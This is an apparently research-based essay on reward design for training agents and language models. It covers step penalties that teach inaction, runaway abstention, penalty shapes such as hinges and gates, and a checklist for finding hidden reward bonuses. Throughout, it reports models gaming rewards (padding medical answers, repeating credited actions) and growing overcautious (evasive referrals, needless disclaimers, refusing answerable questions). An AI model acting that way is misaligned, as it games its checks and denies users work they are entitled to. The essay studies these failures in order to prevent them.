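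## Penalties that are easiest to avoid by doing nothing

An agent works in steps, such as typing a command and reading the result, or moving a motor and sensing what happened. Developers can penalize every step, to save time, or only the harmful ones. An agent that does nothing avoids both kinds of penalty. A perfectly careful agent would also avoid the penalties for harmful steps, but an agent that still makes mistakes risks a penalty with every action. Unless the task reward outweighs that risk, training favors inaction.

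### When the agent can choose how long to continue

As in the driving experiments, a constant reward per step can change an agent's behavior when the agent influences how long an episode lasts, because stopping usually has a fixed value of zero.

Suppose an attempt at a task takes 10 steps and earns 1 if it succeeds. The agent can also quit at once or wander until it reaches the limit of 100 steps. The table shows the average total reward for three choices of the reward per step.

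| Behavior | −0.05 per step | 0 per step | +0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Try, with a 20% chance of success | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Try, with a 90% chance of success | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Wander for 100 steps | −5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

With the step cost, trying earns more than quitting only if the chance of success is above 50%. An untrained agent that succeeds 20% of the time therefore does better by quitting. Practice might raise its success rate to 90%, but an agent that has learned to quit gets no practice. With a positive reward per step, wandering earns the most, no matter how good the agent is at the task.

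Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found both problems in imitation learning in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). In the methods they studied, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert, and the agent gets a higher reward for steps that look like the expert's. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

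The example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes straight through, but an agent could go back from the midpoint to the start once before continuing to the goal. If D is 1/2 for the step to the midpoint, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, the first reward formula gives those steps rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

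A reward with the right sign can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 for every step, so the reward contained no information about the expert. An agent trained with this reward to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the task rewards staying upright. The same reward formula, with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations, failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly.

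A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent's steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of fixing it at zero. Stopping then earns a high reward only if the expert would have stopped there too. With this change, the agent learned the robot-arm tasks.

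### Models that stop answering questions

A language model can quit by declining to answer. Some developers try to reduce false statements with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns more than abstaining on average when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 4, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. This is a sensible rule, but training may not teach it.

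Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose reward on average. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. They tested it on 500 new questions that it could answer well. In all three runs, its median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

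The hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000. The decision to answer depends partly on parameters that all questions share, so learning to abstain on hard questions also made the model abstain on easy ones.

A KL penalty might be expected to prevent this, since the reference model answered nearly everything. But if P is the probability of answering and v is its logit, the training signal for v is

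P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the average reward for answering and v₀ is the reference model's logit. The KL term in the brackets grows as the model moves away, but the factor in front shrinks much faster. When P is 0.00002, the whole signal is multiplied by about 0.00002. Meanwhile the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

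A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The experiment shows how the failure works but not how common it is, because the training mix was built to meet the conditions for collapse. Che and colleagues note that two other projects used λ = 1 and reduced false answers without runaway abstention.

Once answers are rare, group normalization also moves the threshold for answering to 50%, whatever λ is. A group then usually contains at most one answer, and normalization cancels the size of its penalty, much as it cancels the length penalty when every answer is correct. A wrong answer therefore counts as much against answering as a right one counts in favor. If λ is 4.5, the developer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but training also encourages answers when that chance is between 50%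 and 82%.

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, with a score that rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only when people use the model. In the smaller model, this approach raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

### The inaction trap

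In *RLVP*, Li and Shi use the term "inaction trap" for what happens when penalties make an agent passive. Their method is meant to train agents that make phone calls or run commands on people's behalf to follow rules that a reward for the outcome can't teach, such as not calling outside business hours. A fixed program checks each action, penalizes the tokens of any action that breaks a rule, and gives a credit for any action that a rule requires, such as reading a file before changing it. The agent also earns the usual reward for completing the task.

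The danger is greatest when every attempt in a group fails, because the outcome rewards are then equal and only the penalty differs between attempts. Suppose four failed attempts to fix a bug broke the rules 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, and the last broke none because the agent did nothing. If the reward contains only the outcome and the penalty, group normalization gives them advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16 for any positive penalty weight λ. Training then makes the idle attempt more likely, although it was no closer to fixing the bug than the others.

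In the penalty-only training mentioned earlier, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs that a program could check. The only training signal was a penalty for proof steps that produced errors, which the model could avoid by attempting nothing. All three runs ended at zero success. When they added a credit for progress, two runs still collapsed and one reached perfect success. With three kinds of credit and no penalty, no run collapsed.

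The penalties worked much better with an outcome reward. On TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by running real shell commands, Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with their method and five times without it.

| Average | Outcome reward only | With RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
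| Task success | 0.122 | 0.097 |

The agent's violations fell from almost one per productive action to about one per 20, so it did not become safer by doing less. The difference in task success was within one standard deviation. However, both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment can't show whether the penalties would hold back an agent that was good at the work. Li and Shi have better evidence from simpler administration and customer-service tasks, where their agents kept a high success rate, broke almost no rules and took about as many actions as before.

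### Rules for penalizing an agent

Li and Shi derive four design rules from these experiments. Designers should penalize specific bad actions, not a lack of progress, and keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. They should also pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, and make sure that the agent sometimes tries that action in training and can't fake it.

The reason to penalize only specific actions is that an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps. But doing nothing avoids a penalty only if the penalty doesn't apply to idle steps. *My FAULT* (2026) describes an agent trained with penalties based on a diagnosis of its own mistakes. Valid actions that did nothing fell from 3.0% to 1.7% of its steps, while they became more common under two other training methods. With only one run per method, this is weak evidence that a penalty can reduce idle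 steps if it applies to them. Penalizing specific actions is also not enough to prevent collapse, which occurred in the proof experiment even though the penalized errors were specific and easy to check.

An outcome reward doesn't always prevent the trap either. ScienceOne AI trained a model to answer questions about images, which it could crop or enlarge by running code. According to *S1-VL* (2026), half of the reward was for a correct answer, 0.3 for consistent reasoning and 0.2 for using tools efficiently. The efficiency score was perfect for zero or one tool call and fell after that, and the model stopped using tools entirely.

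The efficiency score was the same for zero calls and one, so it can't have favored zero by itself. A tool call added a check on the cropped image, which made a high consistency score harder to earn early in training. The developers then gave zero calls an efficiency score of zero and added a bonus for using a tool at least once, and the collapse did not recur. This supports pairing a penalty with a bonus, even when the task has its own reward.

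Li and Shi's main test of the credit also removed the scripted demonstrations that show the agent how to comply. With both removed, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that succeeded and followed the rules, but this test can't separate the effect of the credit from that of the demonstrations. On a chain of file tasks, removing only the credit meant that more updates had no signal, and the final success rate was lower.

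The demonstrations matter because an agent can't be rewarded for something it never tries. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. Otherwise the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. Every method that relied only on rewards ended at zero success, while a single demonstration raised success on new tasks to 100%.

The evidence against using a model to judge compliance is less clear. Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a model judge that caught every violation but also flagged some innocent actions, in three runs each. Agents trained with the judge never succeeded. Li and Shi describe the rule as decisive in every run, but its average success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, as one perfect run and two complete failures would give.

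The choice of rules also affects whether an agent learns to do nothing. In simulated airline customer service, generic rules such as confirming before a risky call led the agent into inaction within a few rounds of training, because it could comply by never making the call. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided this but did no better than the outcome reward alone. Over 20 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with one set of these rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 without any.

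### Can the agent exploit the credit?

A credit for good actions, like the positive step reward in the first table, can encourage an agent to repeat them. If running a test earns 0.1 and fixing the bug earns 1, ten unnecessary test runs earn as much as the fix. Giving the credit only when a rule requires the action helps, but an agent might still make trivial edits to create a need for more tests.

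*RLVP* contains signs of this problem. When Li and Shi kept the credits and penalties after the agent had learned to comply, it complied excessively and its episodes became bloated, so they recommend phasing these terms out. In a bug-fixing experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, but the agent fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi acknowledge that part of the increase follows directly from rewarding those actions, but they point out that penalized behaviors, such as repeating a failed command, also became rarer, which the credit alone would not explain.

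The repaired image model has a similar incentive. A correct answer with one tool call earns 0.2 more from the tool terms than a correct answer with none, even if the call was unnecessary. The check on the cropped image may discourage useless crops.

One safeguard is to give the credit only if the whole attempt succeeds. In the proof experiment, this was the most consistent of the five signals. But when every attempt fails, the credit is always zero, so it can't help the agent when the outcome reward gives no signal.

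### When breaking a rule makes penalties cheaper

Some robot training enforces limits by multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ after a violation, where δ grows with the violation. A violation with δ = 1 removes all future reward, but a minor one removes only part of it, so the robot still has some reason to act after a mistake. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set δ = 1 for every limit, their simulated four-legged robot earned an average reward of zero. With smaller values for most limits, it earned 682.9 and exceeded its torque limits only 0.5% of the time.

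Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, noticed a problem with adding ordinary penalties to this method. They were training a four-legged robot with an arm to work under lunar gravity, and wanted to discourage high power use and jerky movement. If r is the task reward and c is power use, a violation changes the reward to

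(1 − δ)(r − λc) = (1 − δ)r − (1 − δ)λc.

The penalty shrinks along with the task reward. Fast, forceful movements use more power and tend to break the limits on speed and torque, so the penalty gets smaller just when the robot is making the movements the penalty should discourage.

Breaking a limit raises the reward if the task reward minus the penalty is negative, and lowers it if the difference is positive. If the task reward is 1.0 and the penalty is 0.4, a violation with δ = 0.25 lowers the reward from 0.60 to 0.45. If the task reward is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.8, the same violation raises it from −0.60 to −0.45, and one with δ = 1 raises it to zero. The robot then gains by breaking a limit, just as the agent in the first table gains by quitting.

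Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replace each penalty with a bounded positive reward, exp(−c/μ), where μ sets how quickly the reward falls. For power use, the reward is 1 at zero power and approaches 0 as power rises. Since no term can be negative, a violation cannot raise the total. They write that the original method did not address the issue, but Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed that the total reward is never negative, which also rules out a gain from violations. The new design makes that assumption hold for any combination of terms. Violations still weaken the incentive to save power, because 1 − δ multiplies the positive term.

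The trained robot placed its arm within 3.22 cm of the target on average in simulation and never broke a limit with δ = 1. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a version with ordinary penalties, so the argument for the positive terms depends on the derivation.

Positive terms also reward a robot for standing still. Under the published weights, a motionless, stable robot would receive 1.15 per second for low power use and smooth control, plus 0.2 to 0.4 for stability. Perfect placement of the arm adds 5 per second, which gives a robot that can reach the target a strong incentive to move. But a robot that kept to the speed limit would need the entire 10-second episode to reach the farthest targets, 2.5 meters away, leaving almost no time to collect that reward. The trained robot exceeded the speed limit 11.58% of the time.

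## Penalty shapes that stop paying, and how to check for a bonus

A subtracted penalty gives a model a bonus for moving further from what is penalized only where the penalty keeps falling with distance. A developer can therefore shrink or remove the bonus by making the penalty flat across acceptable outputs. Since 2024, several teams have tested rewards that level off once a score is good, and most found that this protects a model from over-optimization. But in the most direct test on a harmlessness score, flattening made the model less helpful. A flat penalty also removes a safety margin that the slope provided.

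### Comparing the shapes

A linear penalty, λc, has the same slope everywhere. A hinge penalty, λ max(0, c − d), is flat up to the threshold d. A saturating penalty levels off gradually, and its width w controls how gradually. A pass-or-fail gate cancels the task reward of any output above the threshold. The table applies two saturating penalties and a gate to the four answers about household cleaners, again with d = 0.5 and λ = 3, and with w = 0.1.

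| Shape | Composite reward R | Full | Vague | Refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed hinge | r − λw log(1 + e^((c − d)/w)) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| Sigmoid | r − λσ((c − d)/w) | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.18 | −2.07 |
| Gate | r if c ≤ d, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The smoothed hinge gives nearly the same scores as the plain hinge. Its slope is λσ((c − d)/w), which is 0.36 at the full answer's harm score and 0.03 at the vague answer's. The linear penalty's slope is 3 at both. The vague answer's hidden bonus over the full answer falls from 0.75 with the linear penalty to about 0.03 with the smoothed hinge.

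The sigmoid also levels off at the harmful end, so no answer can lose more than λ. But the vague answer still scores higher than the full one. The sigmoid rises mostly in a narrow band around the threshold, and the full answer is close enough to that band to lose 0.36. The full answer ranks first only when λ is below about 1.85. A penalty that levels off can therefore still give a large bonus if it does so too far below the threshold.

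OpenAI used a graded gate to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Every answer that fully complies with the safety policy gets a safety score of 1, and only violations get less. A bare refusal's reward therefore equals its helpfulness score, which the model can raise by offering safe alternatives.

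The fixed score of 1 removes the bonus. Multiplying the task reward by 1 − c would not be enough without it, because the full answer would earn 0.63 and the vague one 0.67.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, about as safe on other requests, and more helpful when its answers were safe. The older method had taught the model either to comply or to refuse. The new method also changed the example answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate.

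A gate that multiplies a negative reward has the same flaw as the robot training in which breaking a limit reduced the penalties. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) subtracts 0.4 for each retrieval fault, then sets the whole reward to zero if the answer contains a hallucinated tool call. An unsafe answer with one retrieval fault earns −0.4, so adding a hallucinated tool call would raise its reward to zero.

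Developers can also combine penalty shapes. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) applies no penalty to interviews in which the model takes fewer than 30 turns. The penalty rises from 0.1 to 1.0 between turns 30 and 40, then stays at 1.0. A 12-turn interview therefore gets no bonus over a 25-turn one, but after turn 40 the penalty gives the model no further reason to stop.

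### Turning a sum into a logical "and"

In 2024, Wang and colleagues derived a smoothed hinge from a question about probability. They wanted a policy whose outputs people would judge good on every property, which a plain sum of reward-model scores doesn't produce. Their method changes each score in three steps.

The developer first centers the score by picking a reference response that is just good enough for the prompt and subtracting its score, which gives z = score − reference score. A raw score has no fixed meaning, but under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(z) is the probability that people prefer the output to the reference. Wang and colleagues treat this as the probability that the output is good.

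The second step takes the logarithm, log σ(z). In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the factor exp(reward/β) then becomes σ(z)^(1/β), so training favors outputs in proportion to their chance of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The transformed score never rises above zero. Its slope is about 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.02 at z = 4.

The third step adds the transformed scores. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

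log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) = log [σ(z₁) σ(z₂)]

If judgments of the two properties are independent for a given output, the product is the probability that the output is good on both, so the sum acts like a logical "and". In the earlier example of two responses with equal raw sums, the products are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.45 for the other. With β = 1, training now favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

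For a classifier that gives probability p of harm, the same transformation uses log(1 − p), the logarithm of the probability that the answer is harmless. In the earlier comparison of answers with harm probabilities of 2% and 0.1%, replacing the logit with log(1 − p) lowers the factor from about 10^13 to 1.2.

The choice of reference determines which outputs reach the flat region. When Wang and colleagues trained for harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, so only outputs that people find clearly more harmless than a refusal reach the flat region. A useful answer that seems slightly riskier than a refusal falls where the slope is still more than half of its full value. When training for both helpfulness and harmlessness, they instead used the median harmlessness of the starting model's responses as the harmlessness reference.

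### The first experiments

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, with reward models of 220 million parameters. For comparison, they also trained on weighted sums of the raw scores and reported the best of nine weights. A response counted as a win only if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained on the transformed sum won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their lead became very large at high divergence.

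They also tested the reward without reinforcement learning, by sampling up to 191 responses and returning the one with the highest score. The transformed sum did better here too. Since this procedure doesn't update the model, the benefit must come from how the reward ranks responses, not from smoother training.

In their single-property experiments, policies trained on the raw harmlessness score often gave evasive answers that told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, much like the therapy advice from Anthropic's early assistant. The transformation made such replies much rarer. This supports the idea that a reward that never levels off encourages stock safe answers, although the reward in these experiments had no helpfulness term to discourage them.

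Centering alone changed nothing, as expected, because it only subtracts a constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid without centering did worse than the raw score. A developer who flattens a learned score at zero without checking what a score of zero means may therefore get worse results than with the raw score.

### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues designed their 2025 method, Preference As Reward, around two principles. The reward should have an upper limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They compare each response with several reference responses from the starting model and average the probabilities of preferring it:

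reward = average of σ(score − reference score)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues used ten references per prompt by default and found that one worked about as well, but using none was much worse.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons. The table shows how often the judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model to the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests. These rates are adjusted for length. They picked the best checkpoint on a separate test set, so it doesn't always have the higher score in the table.

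| Reward | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of training, the model trained on the raw score had collapsed, and the one trained with Preference As Reward had not. But all four rewards had produced a model of about the same quality at some point during training. The method therefore mainly helps developers who train for too long. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't raise peak performance.

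The log-sigmoid helped in the experiments by Wang and colleagues but failed to prevent the decline in those by Fu and colleagues. The choice of reference may explain part of the difference. Well above the reference, the slopes of the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid shrink at the same rate, but Fu and colleagues set the log-sigmoid's reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, so the slope was still steep for responses that were already good. The slope also never reaches zero under either shape. With β = 0.01, moving from z = 4 to an arbitrarily high score would multiply a response's odds at the optimum by about 6 with either one.

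With Preference As Reward, quality still declined late in training for Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Under GRPO, the raw score caused no reward hacking, and Preference As Reward did only slightly better. Fu and colleagues' proof that the sigmoid minimizes noise in the updates fails because its central equation allows only curves that bend upward everywhere, and a sigmoid bends downward above zero. The case for this exact shape is therefore experimental. The experiments reshaped a single measure of quality, so they show the danger of unlimited credit for a good score but not the effect of flattening a subtracted penalty.

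### The Inada-inspired transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues came closer to testing a penalty. They borrowed from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions in economics about how satisfaction depends on consumption. The first piece of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person, and each further piece is worth less. Applied to a harmlessness score that exceeds its threshold by z, their best version is

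T(z) = log(1 + z) if z > 0, and 2z if z ≤ 0.

They added this to an untransformed helpfulness score and trained Gemma 2B on the result. A larger Gemma model then compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the new model won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

Further training runs tested the flattening above the threshold and the steepening below it separately. In the table, 50% means no difference from the plain sum, and ties count as half.

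| Change to the harmlessness score | Harmlessness preference | Helpfulness preference |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened above the threshold and steepened below | 61% | 52% |
| Only steepened below | 57% | 59% |
| Only flattened above | 57% | 27% |

The last row is the most direct published test of the remedy, because its reward differs from the plain sum only in being flat above the threshold. Helpfulness fell sharply, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that the model often evaded questions. If the slope above the threshold had caused overcaution, flattening it should have made the model more helpful.

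This result doesn't follow from the reward formula, so it deserves attention and suspicion. The reported uncertainty of about one percentage point is what 2,000 test prompts would give, and it excludes variation between training runs. The flattening was also weak. The slope of log(1 + z) is still 0.2 at z = 4, about ten times that of the log-sigmoid, and the curve has no upper limit. The paper's samples suggest that the plain sum did reward pointless caution. When asked about hot dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum added that it was not a doctor and could not give medical advice. The full transformation removed this disclaimer, but judging by the table, the steepening deserves at least as much credit as the flattening.

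### Later tests and criticism

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic idea with some reservations. It proves that if a reward must stay between 0 and a fixed limit, the best one for a policy with a KL penalty gives the full reward to every response above a threshold and nothing to those below. The best threshold for each prompt is the average quality that the resulting policy achieves.

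They nevertheless recommend a sigmoid around that threshold, because a small scoring error near a hard cutoff can flip the whole reward. In tests that steered a trained Qwen model during generation, their sigmoid averaged 3.40 and 3.37 with two steering methods, while the raw reward averaged 3.26 and 3.10. A sigmoid centered on the average response, which closely resembles Preference As Reward, averaged 3.30 and 3.18, and simply capping the reward gave 3.29 and 2.96. The same reward model both steered and scored the responses, so GPT-4's judgment is a useful check. In GPT-4's comparisons, their method won or tied against each alternative about two thirds of the time.

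Wang, Lin and colleagues object that a cap treats excellent responses the same as merely acceptable ones. This is a good reason not to flatten a task reward, but it doesn't justify a penalty that still varies among acceptable outputs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the logical "and" more cleanly. It trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. When the reward was a weighted sum, the model's score on lists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to make up for missing the key decision by adding easy advice. Grouping the same criteria so that a group counted only if all its criteria were met raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, and a rewritten version reached 36.8. Every version still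 scored well below the untrained model, partly because the groups were added together.

### The argument for keeping some slope

Developers rarely know exactly where a threshold belongs, and classifiers make mistakes. If harm scores have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer that scores 0.45 has a 31% chance of truly being above 0.5. A hinge at 0.5 gives that answer zero penalty, the same as one that scores 0.05. If riskier answers tend to be more useful, training will push the policy up to the threshold, where an answer has a 50% chance of truly being above it. A penalty that also rises with the score below the threshold would discourage this.

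A developer can get the same protection by moving the threshold. With d = 0.3, an answer at the threshold has only a 2% chance of truly being above 0.5, and the full answer about cleaners, which scores 0.30, is still not penalized. The developer can count the useful answers between 0.3 and 0.5 and decide whether the margin is worth penalizing them. A linear penalty has no stated margin and penalizes every score above zero.

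Uncertainty about the threshold does justify some slope. If we average the hinge penalties over the developer's probability distribution for the threshold, the slope at any score c is λ times the probability that the true threshold is below c. If that distribution is logistic (bell-shaped) and centered on d, the average is exactly the smoothed hinge in the first table. So the slope should be substantial near the threshold and fade below it. It would stay at λ everywhere only if the developer were certain that no output was acceptable.

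A penalty whose slope fades without reaching zero works badly with standard group normalization, because the normalization magnifies even a bonus of 0.03 when all responses in a group have equal task rewards. A developer who uses GRPO therefore needs either a penalty with an exactly flat region or a batch-wide divisor like the one in the *DLER* recipe.

Another objection, mainly to gates, is that if every answer in a group fails, the policy can't learn which ones came closer to passing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, merging all the criteria into a single gate left about two thirds of the answer groups with identical rewards. Partial credit within each group of criteria did about as well as strict pass-or-fail scoring, so the "and" doesn't require a hard gate. Hinges avoid the problem because they keep their slope above the threshold, and OpenAI's gate avoids it by grading violations.

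A hinge still needs a weight, λ, large enough to outweigh the benefit of breaking the limit. For task rewards between 0 and R_max, Pandit and colleagues prove that a hinge on the average cost keeps the excess below ε if λ is at least R_max/ε. With rewards up to 1 and a permitted excess of 0.05, a λ of 20 is enough. A linear penalty with that weight would give the vague answer a bonus of 5 over the full one, while a hinge would give it no bonus. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight.

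A stricter penalty threshold is not always better. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) counted an output as bad if its reward was below 5. In preliminary tests, penalizing only outputs below 3 reduced bad outputs more than penalizing all of those below 5. Developers therefore have to test the threshold, even when they know exactly what they want to prevent.

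### Checking a reward for a hidden bonus

A developer can look for a hidden bonus in five steps. Three of these steps have precedents in published experiments: ranking known outputs, retraining with a flatter penalty, and reading samples. The other two, finding the penalty's minimum and measuring its effect on advantages, follow from the derivation of the hidden bonus. No study has tested the whole procedure.

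The developer starts by finding the lowest value the penalty can take and the outputs that reach it. With a harm classifier, this output may be a refusal. With a length penalty it may be an empty answer, and with an agent it may be doing nothing. A penalty with no lower limit is a warning sign, but a lower limit of zero doesn't make a penalty safe, as the collapse with K3 in the reward showed. This step needs only the formula and a few test outputs, and it shows where training will lead if the task reward is too weak.

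The next step is to use the full reward, with its real weights, to score a set of outputs whose correct order the developer already knows. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Paraphrasing an answer changed the summed reward by about 1 point, which is a measure of noise. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The test revealed the incentive that later made the trained model worse. The order of the outputs matters more than the size of the scores, because multiplying a reward by a positive factor leaves every preference between behaviors the same (*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 2025).

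Ranking can also expose mistakes in a gate. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) has a model commit to a plan for handling a request before it answers. To discourage refusals that merely happen to be safe, the base reward gives a safe answer 2.0 if the plan was correct and −0.5 if it was wrong. But an unsafe answer after a wrong plan gets 0, as does any answer with a malformed plan. Once the plan is wrong, the base reward scores an unsafe answer higher than a safe one. Other terms in the full reward may correct this, so the ranking should include them.

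The third step uses the advantages from actual training batches, since normalization can change the weight the developer chose. The developer selects acceptable outputs to the same prompt that have similar task rewards and plots their advantages against c. If the penalty is flat across these outputs, the points should show no trend. Under a linear penalty with group normalization, the expected slope is −λ divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

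For the four answers about cleaners at λ = 3, that standard deviation is 1.12, so lowering c by 0.1 raises an answer's advantage by about 0.27. Once the group no longer includes the harmful answer, the standard deviation is 0.28 and the same change raises the advantage by about 1.1. Both figures treat the group's mean and standard deviation as fixed. The bonus becomes four times as strong because the policy has improved, so a check at the start of training would miss most of it.

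A trend in the advantages shows that the incentive exists, but not that it changes the model. To test whether it does, the developer retrains with the penalty flattened among acceptable outputs and everything else unchanged, including the slope above the threshold. Moghimi and Ávila Pires made this kind of comparison for driving agents, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues did so for a chatbot. Helpfulness dropped surprisingly in the chatbot experiment, so the developer should repeat each version with several random seeds. The developer should also measure refusals of harmless requests and have an independent judge rate harm, because the penalty's own classifier would repeat the mistakes it made during training. If needless refusals persist with the flat penalty, mislabeled preferences or classifier errors are more likely causes.

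Finally, someone should read the samples with the lowest penalties, since any bonus for distance is largest there. Wang and colleagues found the "consult a professional" shortcut by sorting a heavily trained model's outputs by topic. One theme dominated, and they could then count the replies that contained words such as "therapist" or "lawyer". The reading has to be repeated because new habits appear as training continues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tracks the share of outputs with each named fault. In its creative-writing run, it introduced a penalty for overlong sentimental epilogues at step 50 and one for stray document fragments mid-story at step 175. Each new penalty can have its own slope among acceptable outputs, so the developer has to check it as well.
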